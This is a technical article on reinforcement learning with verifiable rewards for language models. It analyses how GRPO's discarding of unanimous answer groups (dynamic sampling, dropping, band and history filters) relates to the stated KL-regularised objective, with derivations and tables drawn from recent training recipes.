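# Dynamic sampling and zero-advantage filtering: how discarding prompts changes what reinforcement learning optimises

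## The stated objective and the prompts that give no reward gradient

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model answers a prompt, such as a mathematics problem, and the program assigns a reward, usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For mathematics, the program may compare the final answer with a known one; for code, it may run tests. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make right answers more probable.

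Many RLVR systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. In each training step, the model answers each prompt several times, often 8 or 16, and GRPO compares the answers within that group. The comparison is useful only if the group contains both right and wrong answers. Many training recipes therefore discard groups that are all right or all wrong, draw other prompts to replace them, or stop sampling prompts that have become easy for the model. The objective stated in these recipes is still an average over a fixed distribution of prompts, and researchers disagree about how far the filtering departs from it.

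### The objective and its optimum

Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer and $\pi(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Researchers call $\pi$ the policy. Prompts come from a distribution $d_0$ that stays the same throughout training, in practice usually a uniform draw from a dataset. With $r(x,y)$ for the reward, the stated objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}[r(x,y)]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)\Big].$$

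The first term inside the brackets is the expected reward. When rewards are 0 or 1, it equals the pass rate $p$, the probability that the current model answers the prompt correctly. The second term is the KL penalty, which penalizes moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets its weight in the objective.

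*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the objective that RLVR algorithms pursue in different variants, with the penalty optional. Some recipes omit the penalty. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, does so on the grounds that a model learning long chains of reasoning moves far from its starting point anyway.

The optimum has a closed form if the model can set its answer distribution for each prompt independently of all the others. A policy with that freedom is called expressive here. Fix one prompt and define a new distribution by multiplying the reference probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

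$$\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives $r=\beta\log\pi^*-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}+\beta\log Z$. Put this into the bracket of the objective and the $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ terms cancel, which leaves

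$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*).$$

The policy appears only in the last term. That term is never positive and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best answer distribution for the prompt. The formula is much older than language models. Dymetman (2026) traces it through statistical physics and control theory in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, and remarks that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

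The full objective is the average of these brackets, each weighted by $d_0(x)$. An expressive policy can maximise every bracket separately, and multiplying a bracket by a positive weight does not change where its maximum lies, so the optimal policy does not depend on the weights as long as they are positive. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, start from an average over a prompt distribution and derive the same formula, which does not contain the distribution. Doubling the share of geometry problems in the dataset would leave every $\pi^*(\cdot|x)$ unchanged. If a prompt has zero weight, the objective does not constrain the answers to it.

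All of this depends on the idealisation, which the proof in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) makes explicit by maximising over all maps from prompts to answer distributions. A real network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change that helps on one problem may hurt on another, and $d_0$ then determines how much a gain on the first counts against a loss on the second.

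For right-or-wrong rewards the optimum reduces to one number per prompt. If the reference model has pass rate $c$, the optimal pass rate is

$$p^*=\frac{c\,e^{1/\beta}}{1-c+c\,e^{1/\beta}},$$

a result that Wu and colleagues derive with $\beta$ standing for the inverse of the coefficient used here. Every right answer gains probability by the same factor, so the proportions among right answers stay as they were in the reference model. Take a prompt with $c=0.05$. At $\beta=0.5$ the optimal pass rate is 28%, and at $\beta=0.1$ it is 99.9%. Practical coefficients are smaller still: Vojnovic and Yun cite 0.04 as the default in a popular software library. At that value even a prompt that the reference model gets right once in a million attempts has an optimal pass rate above 99.99%. With no penalty at all, any policy that answers every prompt correctly with certainty is optimal, and again $d_0$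 plays no part in saying so.

At the optimum, then, the model solves nearly every prompt it has any chance of solving. Reaching that optimum is difficult because training uses a finite number of sampled answers.

### The advantage within a group

GRPO turns the rewards in a group of $G$ answers into advantages. The advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

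$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If $k$ of the $G$ answers are right, the mean is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. A right answer then has advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$ and a wrong one $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For groups of eight:

| Right answers out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
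|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none in group | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none in group |

In the first and last rows, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Vojnovic and Yun define the result as zero, while *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant to the denominator, which also makes the result zero. *DAPO* gives −1 for a wrong answer where others give 0, but the advantages are identical because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any shift or rescaling of the rewards.

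The training step uses the advantages as multipliers. Leaving aside the clipping that limits the size of each update, the reward part of the gradient for one prompt is

$$g=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i|x),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. A positive advantage makes an answer more probable and a negative one makes it less probable. The single right answer in a group of eight gets a push seven times as strong as the push against each of the seven wrong ones. In a unanimous group every multiplier is zero, and so is the whole sum. If the recipe has a KL penalty, that penalty is the only thing left acting on the group, as Yu and colleagues note.

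Some variants subtract the mean but skip the division. The lone right answer then has advantage 0.875, the seven wrong ones have −0.125 each, and unanimous groups still give zero. In large groups, the division makes GRPO optimise an arcsine transform of the pass rate instead of the pass rate itself. Vojnovic and Yun show that GRPO's stationary policy also differs from $\pi^*$, partly because of this division and partly because of how GRPO estimates its penalty. Even without filtering, GRPO optimises the stated objective imperfectly, so a fair test of filtering has to compare it with unfiltered GRPO as well as with the ideal.

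### How often groups are unanimous

The chance of a unanimous group follows from the pass rate. If the $G$ answers are independent draws, all are right with probability $p^G$ and all are wrong with probability $(1-p)^G$, so

$$P(\text{unanimous})=p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

| Pass rate | $G=8$ | $G=16$ | $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
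| 0.05 or 0.95 | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 92% | 85% | 53% |

If the model solves a prompt half the time, a group of eight answers is almost never all correct or all wrong. At a pass rate of one in twenty, this happens in about two-thirds of groups. Larger groups make it less likely but require proportionally more generated answers, and they don't help if the pass rate is exactly 0 or 1.

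A unanimous group gives little information about its prompt. Wu and colleagues give the standard upper confidence limit on a success probability after $n$ straight failures, $1-\alpha^{1/n}$ at confidence $1-\alpha$. Eight wrong answers out of eight give a 95% limit of 31%. The current model may be unable to solve the prompt, or it may solve it nearly a third of the time and have failed all eight times by chance. In the second case, the pass rate can still have a nonzero gradient that this group did not reveal.

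The overall share of unanimous groups depends on how pass rates are distributed across the dataset. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to 215,608 problems from Big-Math, a mathematics dataset that records the results of 64 attempts at each problem by Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous. Drawing groups of eight directly from the recorded attempts gave 43%, close to the formula's estimate. The share falls slowly as groups grow, from 59% at four answers to 32% at sixteen and 17% at sixty-four.

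They also describe 11.2% of the problems as unanimous at every group size, because Llama failed all 64 attempts at 4.0% of them and succeeded in all 64 at 7.2%. But 64 attempts are too few to support that claim. By the same confidence limit, a problem with no success in 64 attempts could still have a pass rate of 4.6%, so a large enough group would sometimes include a correct answer.

The Big-Math figure describes one frozen model, but the share of unanimous groups changes as pass rates change during training. Yu and colleagues logged a standard GRPO run with groups of eight on MATH, a dataset of competition problems. Of 16,882 recorded steps, 9,922 (58.77%) produced a unanimous group. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. *Act Only When It Pays* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that the proportion of prompts with mixed groups fell to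 around 20% late in a GRPO run on the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math.

One would expect the share of unanimous groups to rise as a model masters its training problems, and *DAPO* reports that the number of prompts with every answer right kept growing during training. The share can fall instead if the model starts out weak. *Selective Rollout* (2026) trained a model to act as an agent in ALFWorld, a simulated household where it carries out tasks through text commands. The share of unanimous groups averaged 42% and drifted slowly downward, which the paper attributes to fewer groups in which every attempt failed. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) found that unanimous groups made up roughly 30% to 99% of each batch across two runs. The larger run used harder problems, and its model could at first solve only about 2% of those in a batch.

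A group can be unanimous because of a limit on answer length rather than the difficulty of its prompt. In a mathematics run described in *Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026), 430 of 902 groups (47.7%) were unanimous, but 41.6% of the training answers had reached the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). The checker can't mark an answer right if it was cut off before reaching a result, so some of the unanimous groups may well have been all wrong because of the limit.

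A third to a half of all groups, and sometimes far more, yield no reward gradient, so it is appealing to remove them. Dynamic sampling, which *DAPO* popularised, discards unanimous groups and draws more prompts until the batch contains only mixed ones. This changes the mix of prompts in the batch. Suppose $d_0$ gives equal weight to two prompts, one with pass rate 0.5 and the other with 0.05. At eight answers each, the first yields a mixed group 99% of the time and the second 34% of the time, so the filtered batch has about three groups from the first prompt for every one from the second. This ratio changes as the model improves on the second prompt, even though $d_0$ stays the same.

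On the other hand, the discarded groups had zero advantages, so keeping them would have added no gradient from the reward term. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026), which proposes a way of choosing prompts before the model answers them, argues that the choice of prompts changes the objective even when the advantages do not change. The stated objective averages over a prompt distribution that does not depend on the model. If a recipe discards prompts according to how the current model performs on them, what is it optimising?

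## The filtering rules in use and what each one discards

The groups a recipe discards, and whether it replaces them, partly determine what it optimises. Recipes use five kinds of filtering rule. The first two remove only unanimous groups. The others also remove mixed groups, or select in advance which prompts the model will answer.

### Dropping

Dropping removes every unanimous group from the loss after the model has generated the batch, and draws no replacements. If the loss contains only the reward term, these groups contribute zero, so dropping them can change only the number used to divide the remaining sum. If 24 of the 48 groups in a batch are unanimous, dividing by 48 gives the same gradient as the unfiltered batch, while dividing by 24 doubles it.

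In *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization*, Li, Liu and Yang (2025) mask out unanimous groups and average the loss over only the groups they keep, which they observe amplifies the update. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide by the number of tokens in the kept groups. If the unanimous groups make up half the batch but hold two-thirds of its tokens, the gradient is three times as large as it would be if divided by all the tokens in the batch. He and colleagues drop the unanimous groups because they would otherwise still affect the loss through any KL or entropy term.

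Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) also use dropping in ScaleRL, the recipe in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They divide advantages by the standard deviation across the whole batch instead of within each group, so dropping increases the gradient less. In the example above, the zero advantages from the 24 unanimous groups reduce that standard deviation to 71% of its value over the mixed groups. If the recipe computes it after dropping, the gradient grows by a factor of 1.41 instead of 2.

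### Dynamic sampling

Khatri and colleagues stress that their rule differs from the dynamic sampling in *DAPO*, which refills the batch. The *DAPO* procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the dataset.
2. Generate a group of answers to each prompt with the current model.
3. Grade the answers, discard the unanimous groups and put the mixed ones in a buffer.
4. If the buffer is not yet full, go back to step 1 without updating the model.
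5. When it is full, compute the advantages and update the model.

Dropping keeps the number of prompts answered per step constant but lets the number of groups in the update vary, while dynamic sampling does the reverse. If half of all groups are unanimous, a ScaleRL batch of 48 prompts yields 24 useful groups, and refilling it to 48 would take about 96 prompts. The refilled update is less noisy because it averages over more groups, but it requires generating twice as many answers.

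Filling a batch requires more sampling as the model improves. *DAPO* uses batches of 512 prompts with 16 answers each. If only 20% of groups are mixed, the share that Zheng and colleagues reported late in their run, filling one batch takes about 2,560 prompts and 41,000 answers. *DAPO* argues that the extra sampling need not slow training much, because in a synchronised system a few very long answers usually determine how long generation takes.

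Papers don't use the names of these rules consistently. Khatri and colleagues use "zero-variance filtering" to mean dropping, but *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) uses it for a rule that resamples until the batch is full. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, lists removing groups with identical rewards and keeping the batch size constant as separate steps, and calls the second "active sampling".

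Dropping and dynamic sampling lose no reward gradient as long as the filter and the advantages use the same reward, which is not always the case. The *DAPO* filter counts right answers, but the reward in that recipe also includes a penalty for answers longer than 16,384 tokens. If all 16 answers in a group are right and one is too long, the rewards differ and the advantages are not zero, yet the filter as written discards the group. The filter in *Magistral* (2025), the paper on Mistral's first reasoning model, compares rewards, so it would keep the group.

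The mismatch is larger in *SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trains agents to repair software. The agents earn credit for intermediate progress, such as opening a relevant file or making a failing test pass, and this credit is added to the advantage from the final outcome. The filter uses only the final outcome, so it discards a group when all 16 attempts at a repair fail, even though some may have made progress that would have produced a gradient. For tasks that require writing a whole repository, it also discards groups in which every attempt passes nearly all or nearly none of the tests, even if the attempts differ.

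When they refill, Cui and colleagues also return discarded tasks to the pool and give difficult tasks more retries than easy ones. The agents' attempts grew longer in the middle and later stages of training, which they attribute mainly to the larger share of difficult tasks.

### Band filters

A band filter keeps a prompt only if its measured pass rate lies between two thresholds. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests symmetric thresholds, such as 0.2 and 0.8, and one-sided ones, such as 0 and 0.6, which remove only easy prompts.

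With groups of eight, the symmetric band keeps groups with two to six right answers. It discards groups with one right answer, even though the right answer in such a group has an advantage of +2.65, the largest possible at this group size. For a prompt with a true pass rate of 0.1, 57% of groups contain both right and wrong answers but only 19% fall inside the band, so the filter discards two-thirds of the groups that carry a reward gradient. At a pass rate of 0.5, it discards about 6% of such groups.

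Many recipes filter problems once, before training starts, and keep only those whose solve rate falls within a set range. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), many models have trained only on problems that the starting model solves 20% to 80% of the time. The limits vary, and *INTELLECT-2* (2025) removed mathematics problems with a measured solve rate below 12.5% or above 50%. The textbook also lists Skywork-OR1 under this practice, but the Skywork-OR1 report by He and colleagues describes a much looser rule that removes only problems the base model always or never solved.

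These filters can remove most of a dataset. *Magistral* cut its set of mathematics problems from 501,000 to 38,000 by filtering for difficulty. In the first pass, an older model, Mistral Large 2, attempted each problem 16 times. The Mistral team then trained a 24-billion-parameter model on the surviving problems and used it to grade the whole original set again, because the weaker model would probably have rejected many hard problems as unsolvable.

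The pass rate used for filtering may come from a different model than the one being trained. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and chose part of their data by how often a 32-billion-parameter model solved each prompt. A filter applied once before training leaves a fixed set of prompts, so the objective can still be an average over a fixed distribution, whereas the prompts kept by an online band change as the model does.

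### History-based exclusion

Other rules use a prompt's earlier pass rate. ScaleRL removes a prompt from all later passes through the dataset once its pass rate reaches 0.9, on the grounds that a prompt which has become easy usually stays easy. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, never sample a prompt again after its pass rate reaches 1. At the start of each training stage, He and colleagues remove the prompts that were fully solved in the stage before. The Mistral team also removed fully solved problems between stages, and brought back harder ones that it had filtered out earlier.

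Senghaas and colleagues say that the excluded prompts would contribute no learning signal, which is true of the group just graded but not necessarily of later ones. A prompt with a true pass rate of 0.9 gets 16 right answers out of 16 in 18.5% of groups. If one such group is enough for exclusion and the pass rate stays the same, the prompt has a 64% chance of being excluded within five visits, although more than four-fifths of its future groups would have contained both right and wrong answers. With the ScaleRL threshold, 15 right answers out of 16 would be enough, and a prompt with a pass rate of 0.8 gets at least 15 right 14% of the time. Permanently excluded prompts are also never graded again, so if the model later forgets how to solve one, the change goes undetected.

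### Predicting pass rates before generation

All the rules so far need answers to grade. A recipe can save that cost by predicting the pass rate first. Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report*, do this in one training stage with 400 puzzle generators, each of which has an adjustable difficulty $d$. They model the pass rate as

$$p(d)=\frac{1}{1+e^{(d-\mu)/s}},$$

where $\mu$ is the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time and $s$ controls how gradually success falls off. Because neither number is known at first, the system keeps a pool of candidate pairs for each generator. It picks a candidate, generates puzzles at the difficulty where that candidate predicts a pass rate of 0.5, and lets the model try them. Candidates that predicted the number of successes well then gain weight. Once this calibration is complete, a simpler rule takes over during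 training: difficulty goes up by one when more than 70% of a group is right and down by one when the whole group is wrong.

The system never generates the puzzles it passes over, so it discards no computed gradients, but many of those puzzles would have produced one. If $\mu=10$ and $s=2$, a puzzle of difficulty 14 has a pass rate of 12%, and a group of 16 answers to it would contain both correct and incorrect answers 87% of the time. The calibration explores only predicted pass rates between 0.25 and 0.75, which here correspond to difficulties from about 8 to 12.

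| Rule | What it removes | Can it lose a non-zero reward gradient? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping | Unanimous groups, without replacement | No, if the filter and the advantages use the same reward |
| Dynamic sampling | Unanimous groups, replaced by groups from other prompts | No, on the same condition |
| Band filter | Unanimous groups and mixed groups outside the thresholds | Yes |
| History-based exclusion | Every later group from a prompt that has become easy | Yes |
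| Prediction before generation | Prompts outside the target range, before the model answers them | Yes, although the recipe never computes it |

### How recipes write the filter down

*DAPO* gives its objective as an expectation over questions $q$ with known answers $a$, drawn from the dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and over groups of outputs $o_1,\dots,o_G$ from the current model. Under the expectation stands a condition:

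$$\text{s.t.}\quad 0<\big|\{o_i \mid \texttt{is\_equivalent}(a,o_i)\}\big|<G.$$

Here "s.t." ("subject to") cannot be a constraint on the model's parameters, although the abbreviation normally introduces a constraint on whatever is being optimised. No model could satisfy the constraint on every draw, because if the answers are independent, every model has some probability of producing a unanimous group. That probability is lowest at a pass rate of 0.5, where it is $2^{1-G}$, or one in 32,768 for groups of 16.

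Two other readings of the condition make sense. Let $L$ be the expression inside the expectation and $M$ the event that the group is mixed. The first reading drops unanimous groups but still divides by the original number of groups, which gives $\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{1}_M L]$, where $\mathbf{1}_M$ is 1 for a mixed group and 0 otherwise. If $L$ contains only the reward term, the condition changes nothing under this reading.

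The second reading is a conditional expectation, $\mathbb{E}[L\mid M]$, and it matches the *DAPO* procedure. Under this reading, the prompts in the batch no longer follow $\mathcal{D}$. They follow

$$\Pr(q\mid M)\;\propto\;\mathcal{D}(q)\,\big(1-p^G-(1-p)^G\big),$$

where $p$ is the current pass rate on $q$. Dropping with division by the kept number estimates the same conditional expectation from fewer groups. To keep the prompts distributed as in $\mathcal{D}$, a recipe would have to generate new answers to the same prompt until it got a mixed group, and for a prompt with pass rate zero it would never finish.

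The condition describes a single training step, because this distribution shifts whenever the pass rates do. The algorithm also treats the sampled answers as fixed when it computes the gradient, so the gradient does not include the update's effect on which prompts pass the filter next time.

Khatri and colleagues write two conditions beside the ScaleRL loss, again under an expectation over prompts drawn from the dataset:

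$$0<\mathrm{mean}(\{r_j\})<1,\qquad \mathrm{pass\_rate}(x)<0.9.$$

For right-or-wrong rewards, the first condition is the same as in *DAPO*, but ScaleRL drops the groups and *DAPO* replaces them, so a reader cannot tell from the formula alone which algorithm to run. The second condition uses the prompt's historical pass rate, which depends on the answers that earlier versions of the model happened to give. Two runs could reach the same parameters with different prompts excluded, so the loss does not depend only on the current parameters.

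Other reports use different notation. *Magistral* requires two answers in the group to have different rewards, though its inequalities, read literally, exclude the first and last answers from the comparison. Senghaas and colleagues describe their filters in words and write an objective with no condition. The most explicit report, by He and colleagues, defines a set of kept prompts, indexed by training step, and sums the loss over that set.

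### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recipes in the table below discard unanimous groups and have no KL penalty.

| Recipe | Unanimous groups | Other selection by pass rate | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DAPO* | Replaced | None described | No |
| Skywork-OR1 (He and colleagues) | Dropped | Solved prompts removed before each stage | No |
| AGPO (Li and colleagues) | Dropped | Part of the dataset limited to pass rates of 0.5 to 0.8 | No |
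| *Magistral* | Filtered out as batches form | Filtering before training; solved prompts removed between stages | No |
| ProRL | Replaced | None described | Yes, with resets |
| ScaleRL (Khatri and colleagues) | Dropped | Prompts removed at a pass rate of 0.9 | No |
| *Olmo 3* | Replaced | Easy prompts removed before training | No |
| INTELLECT-3 (Senghaas and colleagues) | Discarded | Pools by difficulty; prompts removed at a pass rate of 1 | No |
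| ZAYA1-8B (Washbourne and colleagues) | Replaced | First stage limited to pass rates up to 0.75; predicted difficulty in the second | No |
| SWE-MILE (Cui and colleagues) | Replaced, with more retries for difficult tasks | None described | Yes, coefficient 0.001 |

Teams leave out the penalty for different reasons. The Mistral team found that the model moved far from the reference anyway, and did not think the penalty justified the compute needed to keep a copy of the reference model. He and colleagues found that it held back improvement in later stages. Washbourne and colleagues tested strong penalties and found that answers kept getting longer without earning more reward. They trace this to how their system estimated the penalty when an older version of the model had generated part of an answer.

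ZAYA1-8B also departs from the stated objective in how it computes advantages. For most of its reinforcement learning, it divides each reward's difference from the group mean by that mean instead of by the standard deviation, which gives the only correct answer in a group of 16 an advantage of +15. Washbourne and colleagues say that this estimator targets a truncated form of maximum likelihood rather than expected reward.

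ProRL (Prolonged Reinforcement Learning) is the clearest case of dynamic sampling used with a KL penalty. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, describes this combination and how ProRL periodically replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model being trained. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) uses the same kind of reset because the penalty can otherwise dominate the loss and shrink the updates. *BroRL* (2025) builds on a later version of ProRL and keeps both dynamic sampling and the resets.

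Resetting the reference model weakens the link to the stated objective even where a penalty remains. With a fixed reference, the optimal odds of a right answer are the reference odds multiplied by $e^{1/\beta}$. After a reset, the improved model becomes the reference, and the same factor applies again. If each phase reached its optimum, repeated resets would push the pass rate towards 1 on every prompt the model could solve at all, whatever the value of $\beta$.

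*DAPO* and ScaleRL have no KL penalty, so they depart from the textbook objective even before filtering. For these recipes, the comparison has to be with expected reward alone.

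## First view: discarding unanimous groups changes only the size of the step

On the first view, discarding unanimous groups changes the size of each step but not its average direction, provided the reward term is the whole loss. *Prompts Live on an Arc* proves this for dynamic sampling, which it treats as an exception to its claim that the choice of prompts changes the objective.

### Why the filter cancels out

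Draw a prompt from $d_0$, let the current model answer it $G$ times, and write $g$ for the gradient from that group. Let $M$ be the event that the group is mixed and $Z=\Pr(M)$ the overall share of mixed groups. (This $Z$ has nothing to do with the factor $Z(x)$ in the formula for the optimal policy.) Splitting the average gradient into mixed and unanimous groups gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=Z\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid M]+(1-Z)\cdot 0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[g\mid M]=\frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{Z}.$$

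The average gradient is $\mathbb{E}[g]$ in an unfiltered batch and $\mathbb{E}[g\mid M]$ in a filtered one. Filtering divides every entry of this vector by the same number, so the vector gets longer but keeps its direction.

This can look wrong, because the filter multiplies each prompt's share of the batch by $m(x)/Z$, where $m(x)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$ is the prompt's chance of yielding a mixed group. But it also removes all the zeros from the prompt's average gradient, which multiplies that average by $1/m(x)$. Adding up over prompts,

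$$\sum_x \underbrace{\frac{d_0(x)\,m(x)}{Z}}_{\text{share of batch}}\;\underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[g\mid x]}{m(x)}}_{\text{gradient per mixed group}}=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_x d_0(x)\,\mathbb{E}[g\mid x].$$

The factor $m(x)$ cancels for every prompt. A hard prompt appears less often in the filtered batch, but each appearance contributes proportionally more. A prompt with a pass rate of exactly 0 never appears, but it contributed nothing before filtering either.

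Either factor alone gives a misleading answer. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) considers the batch shares and concludes that dynamic sampling biases training toward a narrow band of mid-difficulty problems, which is true of the batch's contents but not of the average update. *Policy Improvement Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the other factor, the average GRPO gradient given that a group is mixed. On its own, that factor would suggest that filtering strongly favours hard prompts.

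Dynamic sampling keeps drawing until it has $B$ mixed groups, so the number of draws is random. *Prompts Live on an Arc* handles this with Wald's identity. Under this identity, the expected sum over a random number of independent draws equals the expected number of draws times the expected value of one draw, as long as the decision to stop depends only on draws already made. Filling the batch takes $B/Z$ draws on average, so the expected sum is $(B/Z)\,\mathbb{E}[g]$, and dividing by $B$ gives $\mathbb{E}[g]/Z$ again.

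The paper lists as a limitation that its link between samplers and objectives assumes that each prompt has a separate gradient, meaning that training on one prompt does not help with another. The result for dynamic sampling does not need that assumption, because the derivation above does not depend on how the prompts' gradients relate. The result also holds when the update is clipped, because clipping acts on a product that includes the advantage, which is zero for every answer in a unanimous group.

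### The gradient from a mixed group

Putting numbers on the two factors requires a formula for the gradient itself. In a group with $k$ right answers, each right answer has advantage $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, so together they have $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and the wrong answers together have the same amount with a minus sign. Write $\bar s_+$ for the average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y|x)$ over the right answers and $\bar s_-$ for the average over the wrong ones. The group's gradient is then

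$$g=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-).$$

Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity because the fraction in front is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Although GRPO divides by it, the standard deviation still sets the strength of the update, which is largest when the rewards are evenly split.

To average over the answers the model might have given, note that the probabilities of all right answers to a prompt add up to $p$. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ over right answers is therefore $\nabla p/p$, and the average over wrong answers is $-\nabla p/(1-p)$. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) uses these two averages to derive the expected update for right-or-wrong rewards. The difference between them is $\nabla p/(p(1-p))$, which gives

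$$\mathbb{E}[g\mid x]=w_G(p)\,\nabla p,\qquad w_G(p)=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{k(G-k)}\big]}{G\,p(1-p)},$$

where $k$ follows a binomial distribution with $G$ trials and success probability $p$. The factor $w_G(p)$ is the effective prompt weight: it multiplies the prompt's pass-rate gradient in the expected update. For groups of eight it is 1.86 at a pass rate of 0.5 and 2.47 at 0.05, and it approaches $\sqrt7\approx2.65$ as the pass rate approaches 0 or 1.

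### An example with two prompts

This example uses the two equally common prompts from the first section, with pass rates of 0.5 and 0.05 and groups of eight. Bay and Yearick use a simplified model in which each prompt has its own single parameter $\theta$ and a pass rate of $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. In this model $\nabla p=p(1-p)$, so a group of $G$ answers with $k$ right always has a gradient of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$.

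| | Pass rate 0.5 | Pass rate 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of prompts drawn | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a group is mixed | 99.2% | 33.7% |
| Share of the filtered batch | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| Average gradient, all groups | 0.464 | 0.117 |
| Average gradient, mixed groups only | 0.468 | 0.349 |
| Contribution to the unfiltered update | 0.232 | 0.059 |
| Contribution to the filtered update | 0.349 | 0.088 |

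Each prompt's contribution is its share of the batch multiplied by its average gradient. Filtering raises the first prompt's share from 50% to about 75% and lowers the second's from 50% to 25.3%. It also makes the second prompt's average gradient 2.97 times as large, because it removes the two-thirds of that prompt's groups that had zero gradient, while the first prompt's average hardly changes. Both contributions therefore grow by a factor of 1.5, which is $1/Z$, where $Z$ is the fraction of groups that are mixed (66%). The second prompt contributes 0.253 times as much as the first both before and after filtering, and the similarity between this ratio and its 25.3% share is a coincidence.

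Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) object to this view in *Learning from Hard Prompts*. They prove that, on hard prompts, dynamic sampling amplifies the average advantage of wrong answers more than that of right ones. At a pass rate of 0.1 with groups of eight, it multiplies the average advantage by 1.92 for wrong answers and 1.00 for right ones. They conclude that the model learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen instead of making the most of rare right ones.

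The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow, because the theorem covers each kind of answer separately and does not account for how many of each the filtered batch contains. Here, filtering raises the proportion of right answers from 10% to 17.6% and lowers that of wrong answers from 90% to 82.4%. Once these counts are included, the total advantages of the right and wrong answers both grow by a factor of 1.76. The filter does not change the advantages in the groups it keeps. The wrong answers had a smaller average advantage before filtering only because that average included the zeros from all-wrong groups.

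Gan and colleagues' remedy does change the direction of the update. It doubles the advantages of right answers, but only in groups where fewer than half the answers are right. At a pass rate of 0.05, this makes the expected gradient from such a group 1.95 times as large. Gan and colleagues report accuracy gains of about 5% over the best of the other methods they tested. Those gains may well be real, but the extra weight on hard prompts would explain them even if dynamic sampling caused no imbalance.

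### The objective that both versions follow

The filtered and unfiltered updates point in the same direction on average, but it is not the direction of the gradient of expected reward, which would need the same weight $w_G(p)$ for every prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show what GRPO increases instead. They consider objectives of the form $\mathbb{E}_{x\sim d_0}[h(p)]$, where $h$ is an increasing function of the pass rate, and work out which $h$ corresponds to which training algorithm.

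In a very large group, the observed mean reward is close to $p$ and the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The expected gradient for a prompt is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\!\left[\frac{r-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

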